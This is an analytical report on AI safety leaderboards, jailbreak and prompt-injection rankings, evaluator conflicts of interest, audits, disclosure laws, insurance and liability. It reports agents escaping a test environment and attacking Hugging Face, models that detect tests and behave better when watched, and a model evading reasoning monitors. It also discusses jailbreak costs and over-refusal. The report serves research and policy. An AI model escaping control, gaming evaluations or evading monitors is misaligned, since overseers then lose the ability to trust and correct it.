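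Separate results for each risk are useful to customers who know which risk worries them, but they are harder to turn into a headline. Coverage is also uneven. Gray Swan had results for 54 models on its misuse benchmarks but only 20 on reward hacking. It had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so averaging each model's results would compare scores from different sets of tests.

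Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In the late November competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Several headlines from one dataset

Arena published a second safety ranking on December 3, a preview covering 15 open-weight models. Its researchers picked 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations, and a model should refuse all of them. Each model received every request five times in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and other AI models judged whether it had helped.

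According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest rate, at 44.2%.

The average nearly doubles, to 28.8%, if a request counts as a failure when the model complied at least once in the five runs. The same runs could support other figures too:

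| What counts as a failure | Average of 15 models | MiniMax M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with a request in all five runs | At most 12% | At most 38% |
| Complying in a single run | 15% | 44.2% |
| Complying in at least one of five runs | 28.8% | 68.3% |
| At least one of five, if runs were independent | 56% | 95% |

The first row gives the highest values the published figures allow. The last row gives the prediction of the formula for repeated attempts (1 − 0.85^5 = 56%). The formula treats every model as average, so the prediction for 15 very different models should be somewhat lower, but the gap is just as clear in the MiniMax column, which does not have that problem. The runs were evidently not independent. Models tended to comply repeatedly with some requests and consistently refuse others. When a model complied with a request at least once, it did so in 2.6 of the five runs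 on average (5 × 15% / 28.8%).

The right figure depends on the purpose. The single-run rate suits a customer worried about an employee who makes one careless request. An attacker can ask again, so the five-run rate is a better measure of misuse, and 15% understates that risk. Applying the formula to the 15% would overstate it, predicting about twice as many failures as Arena observed.

The results also depend on how compliance is defined. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases the model took some action before refusing. Counting those cases as failures would raise the average compliance rate to at least 40%, but that would probably be too harsh, since some of the actions may have been harmless, such as opening a file. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. These rates imply that about half of all runs began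 with a tool.

The choice of requests also affects the average. Models complied with 18.9% of the fraud requests and 11.6% of the cyberattack requests, so a test with more fraud requests would have made the models look worse on average.

### Do the rankings agree?

| Leaderboard | What the testers do | Score | Models | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, November 2024 | Run five public benchmarks | A result for each benchmark | 24, later 81 | Stanford University |
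| AI Security Leaderboard, July 2026 | Try 1,500 jailbreaks in five areas | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | 4 ranked, plus 3 earlier versions | FAR.AI, a non-profit |
| Alignment Index, October 2026 | Examine agents' real work for users | Reliability, based on three kinds of failure | 27 | Arena, which sells evaluations |
| Safety Index, December 2026 | Send harmful and harmless requests | One average, weighted towards refusals | 56 | Artificial Analysis, which sells data and testing |
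| Frontier Hazard Tracker, December 2026 | Run 17 private benchmarks | A failure rate for each benchmark | 78, not all on every test | Gray Swan, which sells AI security |
| Preview of agent safety, December 2026 | Send 735 harmful requests five times each | Share of runs in which the model complies | 15, all open-weight | Arena |

Developers replaced their leading models between rankings, so it is easier to follow developers than individual models. OpenAI's models did well in every ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol shared first place in FAR.AI's test, other OpenAI models were near the top of Arena's Alignment Index, and the two GPT-6.2 models had low failure rates on Gray Swan's benchmarks. Google's models were worse than OpenAI's at resisting jailbreaks in July and again in November, when a different tester assessed a newer model. This is fairly good evidence of a real difference in safeguards.

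SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the easiest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested, but less than three months later Grok 4.7 was among the best behaved in Arena's index. SpaceXAI may have improved its models, but the two rankings also measure different things. An agent can be honest with its user and careful with files, and still answer disguised questions about explosives. Anthropic did better in FAR.AI's ranking than in Arena's, though the difference was smaller. Claude Fable 5 shared first place in FAR.AI's ranking, while Anthropic's models were sixth and ninth in Arena's index.

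The rankings could also differ because the leaderboards treat refusals differently. FAR.AI counts only successful attacks, while Artificial Analysis also counts over-refusal, so a very cautious developer should prefer FAR.AI's ranking.

Even testers using the same method might get different results on different days. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers adjust a model's safeguards after release. A capability score from launch day usually remains a reasonable guide for as long as the model is on sale, but a safety score may become outdated, and customers have no way of noticing the change.

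In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers grade eight companies, rather than individual models, from A to F. The highest grade in the July 2025 edition was a C+, for Anthropic. The grades cover a company's policies and plans as well as its test results, and a company with excellent policies could still sell a model with weak safeguards. The index may therefore help an investor or a regulator more than a customer choosing between two models.

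### How independent are the evaluators?

All the companies behind these rankings also sell something to the firms they rank or to those firms' customers. The most familiar case is Arena, which sells evaluations to developers on its capability leaderboards. It launched the Alignment Index on the day it announced a $200 million investment. In that announcement, IT之家 reports, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in practice, so the safety ranking was part of its pitch. Its two lead investors also have an interest in the result. Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI. These interests partly offset each other, and nothing suggests that they affected the scores.

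Gray Swan has a more direct conflict of interest. It sells protection for AI models, so it benefits when its tests show that models need protecting. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have also sponsored some of its competitions, and its December 2 update credited Meta on the reward hacking benchmark. That update also added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name Gray Swan has used for its own hardened models. The ordinary version was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November competition. If the Cygnet version does much better, the public tracker will also be an advertisement for Gray Swan. The company publishes an independence policy, and labelling the Cygnet result openly is much better than hiding it, but customers should give that result less weight than the others.

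F5, another security company, publishes two rankings in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, one for resistance to common attacks and one for agents. It presents them as a guide for businesses to risk, performance and the cost of secure deployment, all closely related to what F5 sells.

Artificial Analysis consulted many partners. It developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make AI models, and with support from other developers such as AI21 and NAVER. The firm started with the harms that these partners said concerned them most. This probably made the index more relevant to businesses, but it also gave companies that may be ranked some say in what counts as safety. Gray Swan was a partner too, and its five categories of general risk are almost the same as the five in Artificial Analysis's list. The two December rankings are therefore not entirely independent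 in what they measure.

The non-profits do not depend on selling tests, but alarming results help their causes. FAR.AI wants developers to invest more in safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk. Readers therefore have reason to check their methods, and FAR.AI's long report makes this easier than most system cards do.

A smaller concern is bias in AI judges, which Arena found prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. FAR.AI used an OpenAI judge in a test where an OpenAI model shared first place. This bias would not obviously have helped OpenAI, because a judge that rated OpenAI models' answers as especially helpful would have recorded more successful attacks on them. In the human check, false alarms were below 5% for every model.

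Keeping a safety test secret protects it but makes it harder to verify. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking for harmless or badly worded questions, which researchers have found in public tests. As a compromise, FAR.AI publishes its method and offers the unredacted report to governments, developers and established security researchers on request. Arena uses conversations with its users, which developers can't study in advance, though a company with a model in Arena sees the questions that model receives.

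Most of these evaluators have some way of correcting mistakes. FAR.AI sent its report to the companies before publication and asked for factual corrections. Gray Swan has a public log of changes and a way to report errors. Arena's log is the most detailed. In October, Arena changed how it scores agents' use of the command line because simple rules had been misjudging which commands were real failures. Many models moved as a result. Two weeks earlier, it had revised another score that gave models no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena said the old rule had put the newest leading models at a disadvantage.

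Both changes seem sensible. Arena explained them to "the community and our customers", but some of those customers make the newest models. Arena promised to release past scores recalculated under the new methods, which would let outsiders check who gained from the changes.

### Use by developers and journalists

Developers quote outside safety tests when the results are favorable. Gray Swan developed and ran the test behind Anthropic's prompt injection chart for Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic quoted an unnamed outside tester when it launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could decide whether to publish these results, but a developer can't keep its bad results off a public leaderboard.

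FAR.AI hopes that its ranking will make developers compete, and its announcement describes security as a potential "race worth winning". Claude Fable 5 shared first place, but Anthropic left safety results out of the comparison on its Fable 5.2 product page. Timing may explain the omission. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, and by November Anthropic was selling a model two versions newer with revised safeguards. The July result would have been of little use in advertising the old model, and misleading if quoted for the new one. Developers can include a safety ranking in a launch table only if it has results on launch day, as capability rankings do.

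OpenAI had a similar opportunity when it launched GPT-6.2 in November, about a month after its models did very well in Arena's Alignment Index. Because the index predated GPT-6.2, OpenAI could have cited it only as evidence about its earlier work.

It is also too early to say whether any developer has improved its safeguards because of a ranking. FAR.AI gave the companies its unredacted findings so that they could fix the weaknesses. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in biology, but that improvement came before the leaderboard was public, so the public ranking cannot have caused it. Gray Swan's later figures for Gemini 4 Neon do not show whether Google improved its safeguards, because Gray Swan used different attacks and a different score. The best evidence would be results from FAR.AI repeating its July attacks on newer Google and SpaceXAI models. Even then, a better result might come from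 work the companies had already planned.

Journalists have used the rankings at least occasionally. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, discussed the leaderboard in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, which introduced it as the first systematic comparison of the safeguards leading developers use. FAR.AI also let a reporter watch its tool run before publication. 凤凰网科技 covered Arena's preview within a day, with a headline about models that refuse in words after they have started to act. IT之家 mentioned the Alignment Index only at the end of a story about Arena's funding. Gray Swan offers press kits with summaries, charts and logos, which should make its results easier for reporters to use than a 200-page system card.

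These few examples can't show how many customers saw a ranking or changed their minds because of one. Nobody could yet know this for the newest rankings, because on December 5, 2026, Artificial Analysis's Safety Index was four days old and Arena's preview was two days old. Both appeared after the big November launches. The Safety Index may be the most likely to appear in a launch table, because OpenAI included two other Artificial Analysis indexes in its tables for GPT-6 Astra. Arena's preview covers only open-weight models, so customers can't yet use it to compare GPT, Claude and Gemini, but Arena says it will test closed models next by the same method.

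## What would have to change for safety results to count in the market?

Customers can compare models on leaderboards, but they can't check most of what developers say about their own tests. They also rarely pay when a model harms somebody else. By December 2026, researchers, lawmakers and developers had proposed several remedies, some to make safety results easier to trust and others to give buyers or developers a financial reason to care about them.

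### Common reporting

Two developers can give different tests the same name, and a developer can change a test without explaining how. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist meant to prevent this in the parts of a system card that cover chemical and biological risks. It was drawn up after consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. It has about 20 questions for a typical test, including how many items the test had, which version of the model took it, whether the safeguards were on, how well an automatic grader agreed with human ones, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

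Small changes to a test can make its scores hard to compare. For its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published test of laboratory skills with open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but readers could no longer compare o3's score with scores on the original. A developer that followed STREAM would have to describe the questions and the scoring. If those details could help an attacker, the developer could show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the card.

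STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could answer every question about a weak test. It also applies to dangerous-capability evaluations, but a customer comparing models needs to know how well the safeguards work. Under a similar checklist for jailbreaks, developers would have to report who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attackers had and how often the judge was wrong. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, makes seven recommendations for such a standard, because there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

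In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security staff use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity scale, which it wrote with its Glasswing partners, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5.

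The Fable 5 withdrawal shows why a shared scale for grading jailbreaks could be useful. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that the US government shut down access to the model over an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cybersecurity requests. A customer who heard that someone had "jailbroken" Fable 5 could not have known whether the method worked on a few kinds of requests or on almost everything. With a shared scale, a developer could say that nobody had found a jailbreak above a certain grade.

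However, that claim would depend on who did the grading and how hard people had looked for jailbreaks. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to understate their severity, and it may also keep them private. In 2025, OpenAI offered a reward for a universal biological jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent and required participants to keep their findings confidential. A popular model will also attract more attackers than an obscure one, so it may have more known jailbreaks even if it is safer.

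### Outside verification

A checklist can't show whether a developer filled it in honestly. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims using internal information, much as accountants check a company's finances. They propose four levels of assurance. The first roughly matches the best current practice, and they recommend that all developers of leading models start there. The second gives auditors more internal access and relies less on the company's word, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company.

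Customers would find an auditor's conclusion with a level attached much easier to use than a 200-page card. But the conclusion could go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold. They also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and that companies could shop around for a lenient auditor. Their remedies include standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties and a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

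The evaluation group METR has done something close to an audit of Anthropic. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. Its chain of claims included that expected harm from known misalignment was "low" and that unknown severe misalignment was "very unlikely". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the overall conclusion as their best guess, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the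 public report could not have known.

METR had more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

OpenAI has gone further in one respect, by letting evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that leading developers committed in September to giving outsiders "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's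 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with Sam Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
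| METR's November review of Anthropic | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and the models' raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limited access to training, tests and internal use | Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work |

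Some of these terms protect the evaluators' independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, will publish a list of what it asked for and did not get, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the pilot's limits essential, and Apollo used that right within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this could prevent a definite finding. If Apollo had been required to stay silent, its presence at OpenAI might have reassured customers more than it should have.

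These arrangements are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, so a four-month assessment could easily finish after the model it began with has been replaced. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would help. An audit of a company's general safety practices stays relevant for longer than a test of one model, but it is less useful to a customer choosing between two of the company's models.

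### Disclosure laws

A legal duty to publish safety results could keep developers from reporting good results and omitting bad ones. The European Union and California both have such rules for the most capable models, but the rules differ in what the public can see.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each model, which must cover four risks: weapons capable of mass killing, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on their own websites, and a system card can serve as that report.

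| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authorities get | A full report on the model | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
| What the public gets | A summary of results and safeguards, if needed to assess or reduce the risks | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and any role for outside evaluators |
| When | Full report normally due by release | Public report due by release |
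| Allowed omissions | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation of the omission |
| Common test or score | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's deadline is probably the more useful one for customers, because it should stop large developers from releasing a leading model with its benchmark scores and publishing the safety report weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI did with Grok 4.

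Neither set of rules makes developers use the same test, though, so a few paragraphs of prose can satisfy them. Developers also set many of the limits they judge their own models against. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the policies of 12 companies, which commonly include capability thresholds. A customer who knows that a model stayed below its developer's threshold can't tell from that how it compares with a rival model that has a different threshold.

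The laws also leave out most of the failures that customers would pay to avoid. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An AI agent that sends a law firm's files to the wrong person falls far below that threshold. Even full compliance would therefore produce few results that a buyer could use. Catastrophic risk is still a sensible priority for a law, since customers have the least reason to pay for protection against disasters that mostly affect other people.

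Lawmakers could require a short table of results on named public tests. The tests could become too easy, as OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests did, before anyone updated the law, so a regulator would need the power to replace them quickly. Outside researchers have already tried to compile results without such a law. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) organises test results around the EU code and combines them into an index. Such a project needs access to the models but not the developers' approval, so it can include companies that would rather not take part.

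### California's case against OpenAI

Disclosure is only useful if false statements are penalized. California is seeking penalties from OpenAI, which it sued on November 16, 2026, over an incident in July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading assurances to customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

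The state is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants, California courts imposed $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, about $302 million in total. If a court counted violations in a similar way for statements that reached millions of ChatGPT users, the penalty could be very large.

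A win for California could make safety claims more believable, because customers have little reason to trust a claim that a developer can fake without penalty. The allegations mainly concern broad assurances about monitoring and secure testing. A specific claim, such as "this attack succeeded in 1.2% of 5,000 attempts, under these conditions", is easier to check than a promise of strict control, and a developer that makes it is harder to accuse of misleading people. The case may therefore lead developers to publish measurements instead of slogans.

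The threat of lawsuits could also make developers say less. Their lawyers might advise them to disclose only what the law requires, especially since California is now using OpenAI's admission of 80 incidents against it. But withholding information is also risky. Florida sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing serious dangers and suppressing internal warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California's SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise. It requires some disclosure and prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without that exemption, developers would have more reason to avoid publishing any estimate that could later prove wrong.

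### Purchasing rules

A government has more reason than a single customer to pay for a model that refuses to help terrorists, because its citizens would be the victims. Suppose public agencies bought $100 million of a developer's $1 billion in sales, and bought only models that passed a safety test. The developer would risk losing that $100 million if its model failed, so spending $10 million on better safeguards would be an easy decision, whatever other customers wanted.

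The US government already asks for safety documents in some purchases. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a policy, M-26-04, telling agencies that buy language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, user instructions and a way to report problems. This gives a system card some commercial value, since a developer without one may have trouble selling to agencies. But the policy mainly concerns factual accuracy and political neutrality. It sets no maximum jailbreak rate and requires no outside audit. A separate policy from April 2025 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, but each agency can design its own test.

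Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. FAR.AI suggests using its minimum standard in the same way, though both ideas are still proposals.

Large buyers can also press developers to loosen safety restrictions. In January 2026 the US defence secretary ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, not about a test result, but it showed other developers that they could lose a very large customer by keeping a restriction.

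### Insurance and contracts

Insurance could put a visible price on failure rates that customers never see. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 100,000 tasks a year, and each leak of confidential data costs $500. A model that leaks in 1 task out of 10,000 would cause about $5,000 in losses a year, and one that leaks in 1 out of 1,000 would cause $50,000. An insurer that knew both rates would charge at least $45,000 more to cover the second model. The company's finance department would notice the difference without needing to know about prompt injection.

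In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling insurance designed by the start-up Armilla. It pays out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of Brundage's co-authors, has linked insurance to a standard for AI agents that includes repeated testing with attacks. These policies mostly cover particular uses of AI, so a customer can't simply compare premiums for GPT and Claude.

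Other insurers have pulled back from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves customers to bear the loss, which should make them more interested in failure rates if they notice the exclusion before they make a claim. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on requests for such exclusions and to require explicit cover for AI risks in public contracts.

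Insurers also find it hard to measure the risk of an AI model. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but a new model has no history, and its developer may replace it within three months. One flaw could also affect thousands of customers on the same day, so an insurer can't count on only a few of them making claims. It might therefore charge everybody a high price, which would not reward the safer developers.

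Contracts with customers could also make developers pay when their models fail. OpenAI and Anthropic's standard business terms have generally limited their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. A company that spends $200,000 a year on a model and loses $3 million in a leak could recover at most $200,000 under the usual limit. Both developers protect business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, so they are willing to accept some legal risks to make a sale.

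A developer could make a similar promise about prompt injection, such as paying up to $500 for each leak. In the insurance example, the promise would cost $5,000 a year for the safer model and $50,000 for the other. The safer model's developer could afford an offer that would be expensive for its competitor to match, and customers could compare the two without understanding the tests. However, some customers might become careless about what their agents could access, so the developer would probably insist on security rules and argue about whether customers had followed them.

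### Liability for harm to other people

A contract can't help people who never signed it, so they need a law that lets them recover their losses from the developer. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. People will be able to claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the company was careless, although they will still have to show that a defect caused the harm.

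Under the new rules, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case. If the company does not, the court must presume that the product was defective, whereas buyers often fail to assume the worst when a company discloses nothing. The rule gives developers a reason to keep good records of their tests, although the records may become public only after someone has been hurt.

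The rules protect only individuals, so patients injured after an attack on a hospital might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the rules to recover its lost income. It is also unclear when a court would call a model defective because a criminal got around its safeguards. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that a product liability case over a teenager's suicide could proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

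Liability may also make models too cautious. A developer could owe millions for one dangerous answer but nothing for refusing a thousand harmless questions. Customers would partly limit this by switching to a more helpful model.

### A ranking or a minimum standard?

Buyers, insurers and lawmakers need a way to decide what counts as safe enough. They could use a model's rank or require it to pass a minimum standard. FAR.AI publishes both a ranking and a standard. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a set of attacks that a leading model should withstand, given the defences other developers already use. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can pass and still be insecure, but that failing shows it is behind the state of the art.

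A minimum standard makes most sense when attackers can choose among models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try another, so everybody's security depends on the weakest model that attackers can reach. In FAR.AI's July test, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break, at $58. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 would not change an attacker's lowest cost. Raising only Grok to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro would increase that cost to $278, and raising both to the leaders' level would increase it to more than $14,000. A ranking rewards the improvement to Claude Fable 5 even though it would do little for the public.

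The ranking also did not show which of the top two models was safer, because neither failed. For those two, it was no more informative than a list of models that had passed.

A ranking is better than a minimum standard when the customer is at risk. A company that uses an agent to read email benefits from every reduction in the success rate of prompt injections, whatever model its competitors use. If the standard allowed a success rate of up to 5%, a developer at 4% would have no reason to advertise a fall to 1%, and customers would have no easy way to find the better product. The United States uses both for cars, with a legal minimum for crash protection and government star ratings that compare the cars on sale.

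A minimum standard can give the wrong result for models near the threshold. Because FAR.AI's AI judge misses almost a quarter of real successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests could appear to work on about 69%. That is below the 75% needed to count as universal, so the model would pass. A regulator would need a more accurate judge, or human checks of borderline cases, before it could fairly ban a product for failing such a standard.

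A model could also pass by refusing nearly everything. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, addresses this in its FORTRESS leaderboard by ranking models on risk and showing each model's over-refusal score beside it. Artificial Analysis combines both into a single number. It would be simpler for a minimum standard to limit both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and require a model to meet both limits. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences change, and will need to because a model that withstands the popular jailbreaks of 2026 may be easy to break with those of 2027.

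### Would developers game safety scores too?

If customers started choosing models for their safety scores, developers would have the same reasons to manipulate those scores as they have to manipulate capability scores. They could test dozens of private versions and publish the best result, or train a model on the test. McCaslin and colleagues point to such practices in capability testing and warn that they could spread to safety testing. They also cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests with software that recognised a test and reduced its diesel cars' pollution until the test was over. Some AI models already recognise tests, so a model could behave more safely during a test than in ordinary use without anyone at the company having planned it.

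Misleading safety scores could leave customers worse off than they are now. A misleading coding score wastes money, but a hospital that trusts a misleading safety score may give an agent access to records it would otherwise have protected. The best reply is that safety testers can make cheating difficult, and that some attempts to raise a score would also make the model safer. For example, a developer that trains its model to resist every jailbreak on a public list has gamed the test, but attackers who copy jailbreaks from that list will fail.

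Private questions are the most common protection. Gray Swan keeps its test items secret, while Scale Labs uses both public and private ones, which lets a tester compare the two scores. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the public requests and 6% of equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned the public test. Another protection is FAR.AI's method, which can generate new combinations of known techniques for each round, so a developer would have to defend against the techniques themselves.

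Test questions are hard to keep secret with closed models, because these run on the developer's computers and the tester has to send the questions there. The developer could save the questions and train on them, or recognise the tester's account and turn on stricter safeguards. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify, replacing questions after each round and checking whether the model behaves the same way for other customers.

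An auditor with access to internal records could check things that no outside test can: how many versions the developer tried, whether test questions had entered the training data, and whether customers receive the model that earned the score. None of OpenAI's four pilots includes a commitment to check a launch-day score in this way. Transluce's comes closest, because it will examine the quality of the company's internal alignment tests. Even a thorough auditor might miss a model that behaves better when it detects signs that it is being observed. To find such a model, the auditor would need to read its reasoning and compare its behaviour in tests with records of real work, but GPT-6.2 Astra is already better than its predecessor at evading some of the monitors that read its reasoning.
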